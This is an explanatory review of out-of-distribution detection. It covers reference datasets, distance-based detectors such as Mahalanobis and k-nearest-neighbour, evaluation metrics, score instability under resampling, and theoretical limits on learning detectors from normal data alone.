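# Reference datasets in out-of-distribution detection, and what can replace them

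## What out-of-distribution detection compares an input with

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the data the model was built for. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that names foods from photographs, to which some users upload selfies. The classifier can only answer with the name of a food, so without a detector it labels a selfie as some dish, possibly with high confidence. A detector flags the selfie, so the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. In this example, the photographs of food are the in-distribution data, meaning data from the source that counts as normal for the task.

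Nearly every detector consists of a score, which rises as the input looks more unusual, and a threshold. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes the score as s(x, f), where x is the input and f the model, and the threshold as λ. The detector flags x when s(x, f) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. (Some methods reverse the scale, so unusual inputs score low.) If a photograph of soup scores 0.2 and a selfie 0.9, any threshold between the two gives the right decision on both. The hard part is finding a score that separates inputs this well and choosing λ. Practitioners usually do both using a stored sample, called a reference dataset, or a reference corpus when it consists of text.

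An early result shows why a confidence score has to be compared with scores for a sample of normal inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) scored each input by the probability a classifier gave its top answer, treating a low probability as a sign of an abnormal input. They fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence in its top answer was 91%. The network was usually even more confident about real digits, so the score still ranked a noise image as more abnormal than a real digit about 90% of the time.

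The idea is much older than neural networks of this kind. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces it to a 1969 definition that already includes the comparison, describing outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". During the Cold War, radar operators had reason to look for unusual reflections that might come from a new type of aircraft. Engineers who monitored helicopter gearboxes or nuclear plants had many records of normal operation but few or none of catastrophic failure, so they fitted their models to the normal records alone. Moya and Hush named this approach one-class classification in 1996. A well-known version finds the smallest sphere that encloses the normal examples and treats anything outside it as abnormal. Researchers also called the problem novelty detection or anomaly detection.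 According to Yang and colleagues, the term "out-of-distribution detection" dates only from 2017. The newer field mainly added the requirement that a classifier with many classes still classify normal inputs correctly while the detector screens out the rest.

### Embeddings, and inputs near to and far from the normal data

Detectors now usually compare embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes from an input at each layer, rather than raw pixels or letters. In a good embedding, inputs with similar content lie close together. Two photographs of the same dog in different light, for example, may differ in almost every pixel and still have nearby vectors. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes many text detectors as a composition of two functions, d(g(x)), where g produces the embedding and d turns it into a score.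 In one comparison the survey reports, pretrained transformers worked best as g, and older ways of representing text often did worse than chance.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the normal data, so they are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which are plainly different from it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, and handwritten digits and images of textures as far-OOD. These labels depend on which data counts as normal. Handwritten digits, for example, are normal inputs for a classifier trained to recognise digits.

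An input can also differ from the normal data in subject matter or in style. In a semantic shift, the subject matter changes and the input belongs to none of the known classes, like the selfie. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same, but a change in style or recording conditions alters how their members look. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs and then tested on drawings of dogs. Yang and colleagues note that most OOD research targets semantic shift, since people usually want a model to cope with a new style rather than reject it. However, there may be good reason for a medical system to be cautious and reject any scan that differs from its training data, and factory inspectors look for changes in the surface of a familiar object.

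A reference dataset does not determine which differences make an input out-of-distribution. A folder of dog photographs, for example, is a sample of both dogs and photographs, so someone has to decide whether a drawing of a dog should count as in-distribution. In practice, people often make this decision implicitly when they choose an embedding, because a detector can react only to differences that the embedding preserves.

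### How researchers measure detectors

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen normal one.

Suppose four photographs of food score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three selfies score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each selfie with each food photograph gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The selfies at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all four food photographs, and the selfie at 0.4 scores higher than three of them. The selfie therefore has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is about 92%. Perfect separation would give 100%, and random scores would average 50%.

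AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient for comparing methods and somewhat misleading about their use, because a working detector has to operate at one threshold. Researchers therefore often add FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. It is the error rate on one group of inputs when the detector handles 95% of the other group correctly. Unfortunately, papers disagree about which group is which:

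- In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the threshold lets through 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that get through with them.
- In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, the threshold catches 95% of abnormal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm.

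The seven scores above show that the two definitions give different error rates. With so few inputs, 95% means all of them. Catching every selfie requires a threshold of 0.4 or lower, which also flags the food photograph at 0.6, an error rate of one in four. Accepting every food photograph requires a threshold above 0.6, which misses the selfie at 0.4, an error rate of one in three. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another and switch between the two definitions without saying so. An FPR95 figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the definition used.

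Neither number reflects how rare abnormal inputs are, which causes a further problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of the normal ones. Those rates are strong by most published standards, but they produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real. Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

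### The four jobs of reference data

A detector can draw on reference data at four separate points, and descriptions of detectors often run them together.

The most obvious use of reference data is to fit the score. A detector that measures how far an input lies from normal examples needs those examples or a summary of them. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, uses their averages and spreads to measure distance relative to how widely the normal data scatter.

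Reference data can also supply examples of the abnormal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors against an auxiliary outlier set, a sample of abnormal data taken from elsewhere, and detection improved significantly on both images and text. There is a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score is the ratio

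p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

where p_ood(x) says how common the input x is among abnormal data and p_id(x) how common it is among normal data. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more abnormal inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Normal examples can inform only the bottom half of this fraction. A detector that ranks inputs purely by how rare they are among normal data has in effect assumed that the top half is constant, with abnormal inputs spread evenly over everything that could arrive. Sometimes that is a reasonable guess. It fails when the abnormal inputs cluster in places where normal inputs are also fairly common.

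Most detectors also have a few numerical settings, such as how many neighbours to use or how strongly to clip large values inside the network. Researchers usually choose these settings by trying the detector on a held-out sample that includes abnormal data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different samples of this kind and found that the choice of sample could change which detector performed best.

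Reference data is also needed to set the threshold, a use that people easily forget. We can't tell whether a score of 0.6 is high without knowing what normal inputs score. To promise a false-alarm rate of 5%, we have to measure the scores of normal inputs and set the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed. Promising a lower rate requires more inputs.

Methods advertised as needing no data often remove only one of these uses of data. For example, the method of Mondal and colleagues needs no abnormal sample for tuning, as the paper's title specifies, but it still uses the full labelled training set. It hides some of the classes, retrains the network on the rest and treats the hidden classes as abnormal. For CIFAR-10, this meant training a separate network for each of fifty different splits of the classes.

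Other common terms need similar care. A post-hoc detector works on a finished model without retraining it, but it may still need thousands of stored examples. A label-free detector needs no class labels but still needs examples. A reference-free score, such as Hendrycks and Gimpel's top-answer probability, requires the least because it is computed from the model and the input alone, though someone still has to choose its threshold. Lang and colleagues sort text detectors into three classes by the data they require, and all three include normal examples: labelled or unlabelled normal examples alone, or normal examples together with abnormal ones.

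### Why something has to specify the task

Even with a better model, an out-of-distribution detector needs something to compare an input with. The question "Which flights leave for Lisbon on Friday morning?" is routine for a travel company's assistant but out of distribution for a bank's. A detector that uses only the words of the question must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

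Using a separate threshold for each company does not make a shared score work. Suppose both companies also receive the question "What is my account balance?" The travel company must accept the flight question and flag the balance question, so the balance question must have the higher score. The bank must do the reverse, so it needs the flight question to have the higher score, and a shared score cannot rank the two questions both ways.

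The same conflict appears in AUROC. A travel company and a bank could test the same score on the same set of travel and banking questions, with the banking questions abnormal for the travel company and the travel questions abnormal for the bank. If the score is computed from the words alone and its AUROC is 90% for the travel company, its AUROC is 10% for the bank, because every pair ordered correctly for one is ordered incorrectly for the other. For any such score, the two figures average 50%, which is chance.

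Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, make a related argument about sensors and cameras. A raised heart rate is normal during exercise but may signal an emergency at rest, so they treat abnormality as a relation between an observation and the conditions under which it occurs. They also explain why a larger reference dataset can make detection worse. Suppose flight questions are 10% of the travel assistant's traffic and 0.01% of the bank's, and one firm runs both assistants and pools equal amounts of their logs into one reference dataset. Flight questions now make up about 5% of the dataset, and a detector fitted to it will accept them at the bank. They argue that checking an input against each set of conditions and keeping the best or the worst match doesn't help either, because the best match hides real anomalies and the worst match exaggerates harmless differences.

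This argument applies only to inputs that are normal for one task and abnormal for another, which tend to be fluent, sensible inputs meant for a different service. Random characters or a corrupted file are abnormal for both the bank and the travel company, so a score based on the input alone might still catch them. Where tasks disagree, something has to specify the task for the detector, but it doesn't have to be a stored sample. Lang and colleagues describe an image detector that works from the names of the normal classes, for which a language model writes descriptions. A written statement of what the assistant is for might also work.

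An input could also be compared with the model's weights, which is why Valdenegro-Toro's score depends on the model f as well as the input x. The weights of a classifier trained only to sort travel requests contain information about travel, so a score computed from them can differ from one computed from the bank's classifier. If both companies build their assistants on the same general-purpose language model, f is the same for both, and the information about each company's task has to come from somewhere else.

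## Distance to stored training examples

An image classifier's labelled training photographs already describe its task, and the standard detectors reuse them. These detectors run each photograph through the network, store the embeddings or a summary of them, and score a new image by the distance between its embedding and the stored embeddings or summary.

### Class means and a shared covariance

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Write z for the embedding of an image. For each class c, the detector averages the embeddings of the N_c training images in that class:

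μ_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of z_i over the images in class c.

It then measures how the images scatter around their own class means, pooling all N training images:

S = (1/N) × the sum of (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ over all images, each with the mean of its own class.

S is a covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

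M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Lee and colleagues use the negative of this number, so that a high value means a normal image. The inverse matrix S⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where normal images vary a lot. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1. An image 3 units from the class mean in the first number scores 3²/3² = 1, which is typical of normal images. An image 3 units away in the second number scores 3²/1² = 9 and looks unusual, although both images are the same ordinary distance from the mean.

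All classes share one matrix because a single class usually has too few examples to fit its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. In CIFAR-100, for example, each class has 500 training images, while one of the networks Lee and colleagues used produces embeddings of 512 numbers. With fewer images than dimensions, a class's embeddings have no spread in some directions, so its matrix has no inverse.

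The score suits classes whose embeddings form Gaussian clouds, bell-shaped in every direction and with the same shape for each class. If the classes form such clouds, the probability of each class given an embedding has exactly the form that the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. This was a reason to hope for Gaussian clouds but not proof of them, since other arrangements of the data can lead to the same last layer. Still, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

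Lee and colleagues' published results also relied on abnormal examples. Their full method nudges each image towards the nearest class before scoring it, computes the score at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. They chose the weights and the size of the nudge using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same abnormal collection used for testing. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the detector caught 90.9% of images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. ODIN, the strongest earlier method, caught 45.6%. It rescales the classifier's outputs and also nudges the input.

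Lee and colleagues then replaced the abnormal images used for tuning with normal images they had altered to mislead the classifier. The detector caught 56.6% of LSUN photographs, down from 90.9%, and 41.9% of house-number photographs, down from 91.9%. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of LSUN photographs caught fell by less than one percentage point. So the detector sometimes worked nearly as well without abnormal examples, but nobody could have known when it would from the normal data alone.

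To set up this detector for a new task, developers collect labelled examples of every class, run them through a suitable network, and store one mean per class, the matrix S and a threshold. They can then discard the images, unless they later retrain the network. Retraining changes the embeddings, so all the stored values have to be recomputed from the images. Adding a class to an existing task takes less work. The network stays the same, but developers still need examples of the new class. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, and give that covariance a weight of 1/(C + 1) in the shared matrix, where C is the number of existing classes.

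### The distance to the k-th nearest example

Storing the embeddings themselves avoids any assumption about the shape of a class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked the Gaussian assumption with a standard statistical test, which rejected it for every class. Their own detector divides each embedding by its length, so that all of them have length 1, and stores the results for the training images. For a new image with scaled embedding z, the score is

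r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z_(k) is the k-th closest stored embedding and the bars denote ordinary distance. With k = 1, a single stray image in the stored set would make everything near it look normal. A larger k requires a whole neighbourhood of normal images. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection with roughly 1,000 photographs in each of 1,000 classes.

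The stored set can also supply the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a procedure that computes the k-th-neighbour distance for each stored example and takes the threshold from those distances. With 10,000 examples and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance. This may be too low if the same images also trained the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that classes often contract into tight clusters on the training images but not on new ones. New normal images would then lie further from the stored examples and cause more than 5% false alarms. Setting the threshold on held-out normal images avoids this problem but requires collecting those images.

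Scaling the embeddings to length 1 cut FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. FPR95 here is the share of abnormal images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones. Without the scaling, many normal images looked isolated, because normal images tend to produce longer embeddings than abnormal ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

On a standard ImageNet classifier, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 54.7% across four abnormal collections, against 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was 84.4%, while Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance at 55.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the Gaussian assumption, which is harder to satisfy with 1,000 varied classes. That may be only part of the explanation, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that later work found scaling the embeddings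 fixed much of the problem with Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet too. This suggests that the problem lay more in the raw embeddings than in measuring distance to class means.

The embedding also mattered to the nearest-neighbour detector. When Sun and colleagues used a network trained explicitly to pull images of the same class together, FPR95 fell from 54.7% to 38.5%. But the detector did not always give the best results. With the standard classifier, it wrongly accepted 78% of photographs of places, while a detector using only the classifier's highest class probability accepted 74%.

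Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour detector needs no class labels of its own, but it needs more storage. The ImageNet network produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so a million stored embeddings come to about 2 billion numbers, while the class means and shared matrix for Mahalanobis distance come to about 6 million. A random 1% of the embeddings, or about ten images per class, worked almost as well as all of them, with an FPR95 of 39.2% instead of 38.5% on the better network. The experiment shows that a good embedding needs few stored examples, but the network had still learned from the full million images, so ten images per class may not be enough to produce a good embedding.

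### How much a verdict depends on the sample

Even when a detector's average accuracy stays the same with a small reference dataset, its treatment of individual inputs may depend on which examples the dataset happens to contain. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this effect by keeping the network and the input fixed and redrawing the reference set 200 times, sampling with replacement within each class so that class sizes stayed the same. This procedure, the bootstrap, is a standard substitute for collecting fresh data. They call the standard deviation of an input's score across the redraws its verdict instability.

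The reworked detector uses a simpler method related to both Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. Its score is the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for embeddings unusually close to the mean of the whole reference set. The simpler method makes the mathematics manageable.

Take an input at distance r from the nearest class mean, and let u be the direction from the mean to the input, as a vector of length 1. A different sample of the class would shift the mean by some small vector δ. The new distance is

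√(r² − 2r(u·δ) + ‖δ‖²) ≈ r − u·δ,

where u·δ is the part of the shift that points along u. Sideways shifts hardly matter. If the input is 10 units away and the mean moves 0.1 units towards it, the distance falls by 0.1, but if the mean moves 0.1 units sideways, the distance rises by only 0.0005.

We therefore need to know only how much the mean moves along u. Project every example of the class onto that direction, which gives one number per example, and let σ(u) be the standard deviation of those numbers. The position of the mean along u is the average of n_c such numbers, where n_c is the count of reference examples in the class, and an average of n independent values has a standard deviation √n times smaller than a single value. So

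verdict instability ≈ σ(u) / √n_c.

The full formula adds a term for the penalty, which is zero for most inputs in some of the datasets. It contains no constants fitted to the results. Lee and Kang compared its predictions with the measured instability on ordinary photographs and on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images:

| Reference set | References per class | Classes | R² | Median of measured ÷ predicted |
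|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 5 | 0.918 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 50 | 0.820 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet-1k | 400 | 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.976 |
| DermaMNIST | 769 to 4,693 | 3 | 0.974 | 1.005 |
| DermaMNIST | 80 to 4,693 | 7 | 0.923 | 0.976 |

R² is the squared correlation between prediction and measurement, so a value of 1 would mean that the predicted pattern across inputs matches the measured one perfectly. The predicted sizes are also correct to within about 5% (last column). Most of the remaining error occurs because a redraw sometimes changes which class mean is nearest. With a correction for this, R² is at least 0.92 in every row.

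The skin-lesion images are useful for testing whether the number of references per class matters, since the rarest of the seven lesion types has 80 and the most common has 4,693. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count and changed nothing else, R² fell from 0.923 to 0.276. Rare lesions might also differ from common ones in other ways, so Lee and Kang repeated the test on ImageNet with counts assigned to classes at random, and the count mattered there too. They also fitted the same ImageNet classes once with 400 references and once with 50. The formula predicts 2.83 times as much instability with 50, and they measured 2.73 times as much.

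A given amount of instability matters only if the score is near the threshold. If scores vary roughly as a bell curve across redraws, the probability that a redraw reverses the verdict is

Φ(−margin / instability),

where the margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.

Suppose an input's score is 0.1 from the threshold and the dispersion σ(u) is 1. If the nearest class has 80 references, the instability is 1/√80 ≈ 0.112. The margin of 0.1 is then 0.89 times the instability, and the verdict flips in about 19% of redraws. If the class has 4,693 references, the instability is about 0.0146, the margin is almost seven times as large, and the verdict practically never flips. Reducing the flip rate to 5% would take about 270 references, and reducing it to 1% would take about 540. The required count is inversely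 proportional to the square of the distance from the threshold, so an input half as far away would need four times as many references for the same flip rate.

These numbers apply to a fixed threshold and network. A team that collected a new reference dataset would probably also reset the threshold and might retrain the network, and either change could affect the flip rate. A stable decision can also be wrong. If the embedding places an abnormal image among the normal ones, a larger reference set makes the detector accept it more consistently.

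Lee and Kang also studied abstention, where a system passes its most uncertain cases to a person. When they used Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score, abstaining on the highest-scoring inputs left scores that were less reproducible than if the system had abstained at random. Averaged over different rates of abstention, the remaining inputs were 3.9% more unstable on CIFAR-100, 3.2% on ImageNet and 13.1% on the skin lesions. By contrast, a score based on the spread of distances to stored examples reduced instability by 7.0%, 8.8% and 19.7% respectively.

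This happens because a class typically forms a cloud in the embedding that is long in a few directions and thin in many others. Normal images differ from their class mean mostly along the long directions. An image from an unrelated source differs in no particular direction, so most of the difference falls along the thin ones, where the dispersion is small and the mean hardly moves between redraws. Distance detectors therefore give their highest scores to the inputs whose scores are most reproducible. More data does not change this. On CIFAR-100, increasing the references per class from 25 to 400 cut average instability from 0.908 to 0.260, but Mahalanobis distance remained worse than random abstention at every size.

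The experiment averaged the instability of scores and did not count reversed verdicts, so the practical importance of this result is easy to overstate. A normal image deep inside its class can have an unstable score without being in danger of crossing the threshold. A team that wants to avoid reversals should send people the cases where the margin is small relative to the instability. The formula lets the team estimate that instability from its existing reference set. Distance and uncertainty scores can also be useful for other kinds of abstention. In the same study, abstaining based on the top-answer probability was much better than chance at removing misclassified images.

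### Why no detector wins everywhere

Which of these detectors works best also depends on the data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and the top-answer probability under the same conditions on 16 pairs of normal and abnormal image collections. They tuned no method on abnormal examples and used only the last layer before the output for Mahalanobis distance. No method beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance did best overall, with a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and than the top-answer probability on 14.

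With only 10% of the training images, the order reversed. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on just 3 of the 16 pairs and the top-answer probability on 7. Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. In support, they tested a score that uses the average squared distance to stored examples of each class and needs no such matrix. It beat Mahalanobis distance on only 4 pairs with the full data but on 10 with the reduced data. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that 1% of the stored embeddings is enough, but Tajwar and colleagues also trained the network on the reduced data. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when a task has few examples, rather than when a developer chooses to store few.

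Two artificial datasets from the same study show why the better method can change even with plenty of data. Each has two normal classes that a straight line separates perfectly. In the first, the abnormal points lie far from both classes and from the line. The classifier is very confident about points far from its boundary, so the top-answer probability ranks every abnormal point as more normal than every normal one, an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training example gives 100%. In the second, the abnormal points lie close to the line, with a few stray normal points near them. The classifier is uncertain about the abnormal points, so the top-answer probability gives 100%. Distance gives 32.5%, because the stray points put normal training examples close to the abnormal points.

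A much larger comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026), found the same inconsistency among newer detectors. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, such as blending pairs of images or defending against deliberately misleading inputs. It ran each detector on eight abnormal test sets, ranging from photographs similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

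No detector was best for every network. The kind of abnormal data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. Another 21% came from the particular pairing of detector and network, beyond how good either was on average. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before scoring, had the best average rank. It did very well on the original version of ResNet-50, which researchers commonly use to develop such methods, but its results varied widely across the other networks. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images, had the second-best average rank and was much more consistent.

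Average detection AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly, because some methods that improve accuracy also compress the embeddings and make normal and abnormal images overlap more. For networks with standard training, Krumpl and colleagues consider the detectors that lead established benchmarks reliable in most cases. For networks with more elaborate training, they recommend either using detectors that rely on distances or feature statistics, including nearest neighbours, or testing the candidates on the network itself. Such a test requires abnormal images, and their own comparison used some to tune detectors with adjustable settings.

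Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose a detector without abnormal data. They took eight measurements of how tightly and regularly a network's embeddings of its normal training data cluster by class, and used these to predict a shortlist of good detectors. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and applied it to another. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector applied everywhere. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortlist's benefit, because it counts only the best detector on the list, and a user without abnormal data would not know which one that is. Still, the result suggests that detector rankings vary for reasons that can be measured in advance.

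### Whether distance answers the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption behind all of these comparisons, that distance or uncertainty is a sensible thing to measure. A distance detector checks whether an input's embedding is far from those of the training data, and the top-answer probability indicates whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different source, and Li and colleagues consider this mismatch too basic for a better formula to fix.

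Their simplest example is a network they trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. This task did not require learning what separates a cat from a dog, and the network's embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Adding more photographs of cats to the reference set would not help much, because the difference between cats and dogs is missing from the embedding.

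To see how common this is, they trained a linear classifier directly on the embeddings of both normal and abnormal images, which no real detector could do. They treat its errors as unavoidable for any detector that uses those embeddings. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a detector with a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses. On ImageNet and a collection of similar photographs from other classes, some error remained even for a very large network trained on images from across the internet, where it was above 5%. The practical detectors all did worse than the linear classifier, so this limit was not what held them back.

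Much of their extra error came from irrelevant features. An embedding may preserve the difference between normal and abnormal images in a few directions and contain hundreds of others that only add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used the abnormal images to select the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one abnormal collection made detection worse on others, so no single set could be chosen in advance.

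Uncertainty has a separate problem, because normal images can be ambiguous. A photograph that contains objects from several ImageNet classes has more than one correct label, and a good classifier should be unsure about it. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with abnormal ones, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Similarly, in the 56-network study, the top-answer probability separated abnormal images from correctly classified normal ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified normal ones with only 67.7%. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was 89.1% in the first comparison and 84.0% in the second, so this part of the criticism applies much less to distance.

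More training data can make an uncertainty detector worse. Some methods estimate uncertainty about a network's weights, which in theory should be high for unfamiliar inputs. But this uncertainty shrinks for all inputs as the training set grows. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added normal examples.

The best available reply to the criticism of distance comes from earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who proved that thresholding the distance to the k-th neighbour gives the same decisions as thresholding an estimate of the probability that the input is normal. If the k-th neighbour is close, many normal embeddings lie in a small region, so the estimated density of normal data there is high. By this argument, distance does indicate whether an input is normal. However, the proof assumes that abnormal inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere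 outside the dense regions of normal data and never appear inside them. The example above violates this assumption, because the dogs' embeddings lie among those of the cats.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how this assumption can make detection worse. Suppose normal inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and abnormal ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector given the exact normal distribution ranks each number by its distance from 0, so it scores −2 and 2 as equally abnormal. Its AUROC is about 86%. Ranking the numbers from low to high gives about 92%, but that ranking makes sense only if one knows that abnormal inputs tend to be high.

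How much this matters in practice depends on the inputs the detector receives. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with well-clustered embeddings, Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.9% on plainly different images such as textures and house numbers. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such detectors are fundamentally misconceived, if "misconceived" means useless. With the same classifier and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 39% of abnormal images at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones. Distance therefore works well for detecting far-OOD inputs but misses many near-OOD inputs. Li and colleagues are right that a high benchmark average does not guarantee good performance on a new kind of input.

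They describe adding a class for "anything else" as the most natural way to correct the mismatch, but they found that this works only when the class's training examples resemble the abnormal inputs the network later receives. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as abnormal but often failed to recognise hamsters and mice as abnormal, because they look more like porcupines than like cups.

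## Training and tuning detectors on examples from other datasets

A detector fitted only to normal data depends on a guess about what abnormal data look like, so researchers began adding a second reference dataset of abnormal examples. They usually take these examples from another dataset or generate them, because before a system is in use, they can seldom collect the abnormal inputs it will receive.

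### What normal examples alone cannot guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learner that sees only normal data can be sure of finding a good detector. The learner receives n normal examples and picks a detector from a fixed set, such as all those a given neural network can represent. Detection counts as learnable if, as n grows, the chosen detector's error approaches the lowest error in the set, at a rate that holds for every combination of normal and abnormal data the learner might face. Such guarantees can hold for every possible source of data in ordinary classification, but according to an expanded version of the same work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they cannot in OOD detection, whether one measures error at a threshold or by AUROC.

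The main obstacle is overlap between normal and abnormal data. Suppose normal inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs are abnormal. If the abnormal numbers all fall between 8 and 10, the best detector flags everything above 8. It catches every abnormal number but also flags a fifth of the normal ones, so it misclassifies 10% of all inputs. If the abnormal numbers fall between 0 and 2, flagging everything below 2 works equally well. The normal training data are the same in both cases, so the learner has no way to choose between the two detectors, however many examples it receives.

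Now suppose the abnormal numbers could fill any one of five stretches: 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on. A detector that flags a share s of the whole range wrongly flags a share s of the normal numbers. Averaged over the five cases, it misses a share 1 − s of the abnormal ones. Its average error is therefore

½ × s + ½ × (1 − s) = 50%,

whichever numbers it flags. In at least one of the five cases it does no better than a coin toss, although someone who knew where the abnormal numbers fell could reduce the error to 10%.

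Fang and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for detection to be learnable when there are only finitely many possible sources of normal data. For each source, there must be a detector that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result both at accepting normal inputs and at flagging abnormal inputs from any source that might accompany them. The example above fails this condition because flagging nothing is best for the normal numbers but misses every abnormal one.

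Ruling out overlap between normal and abnormal data is not enough to make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose the abnormal source always produces the same number, which the normal source never produces. After any finite sample of normal numbers, infinitely many others remain unseen, and any of them could be the abnormal one. Accepting all unseen numbers lets the abnormal one through, while flagging them all rejects almost every new normal number. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that without further assumptions no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap, where α is the share of inputs that are abnormal. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are abnormal. The proof also disproved the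 2022 paper's conjecture that detection would be learnable with sets of detectors this simple.

Suppose every abnormal input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. A detector that accepts inputs within τ of a normal training example and flags the rest will then never accept an abnormal input, and it will flag fewer normal ones as training examples accumulate. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

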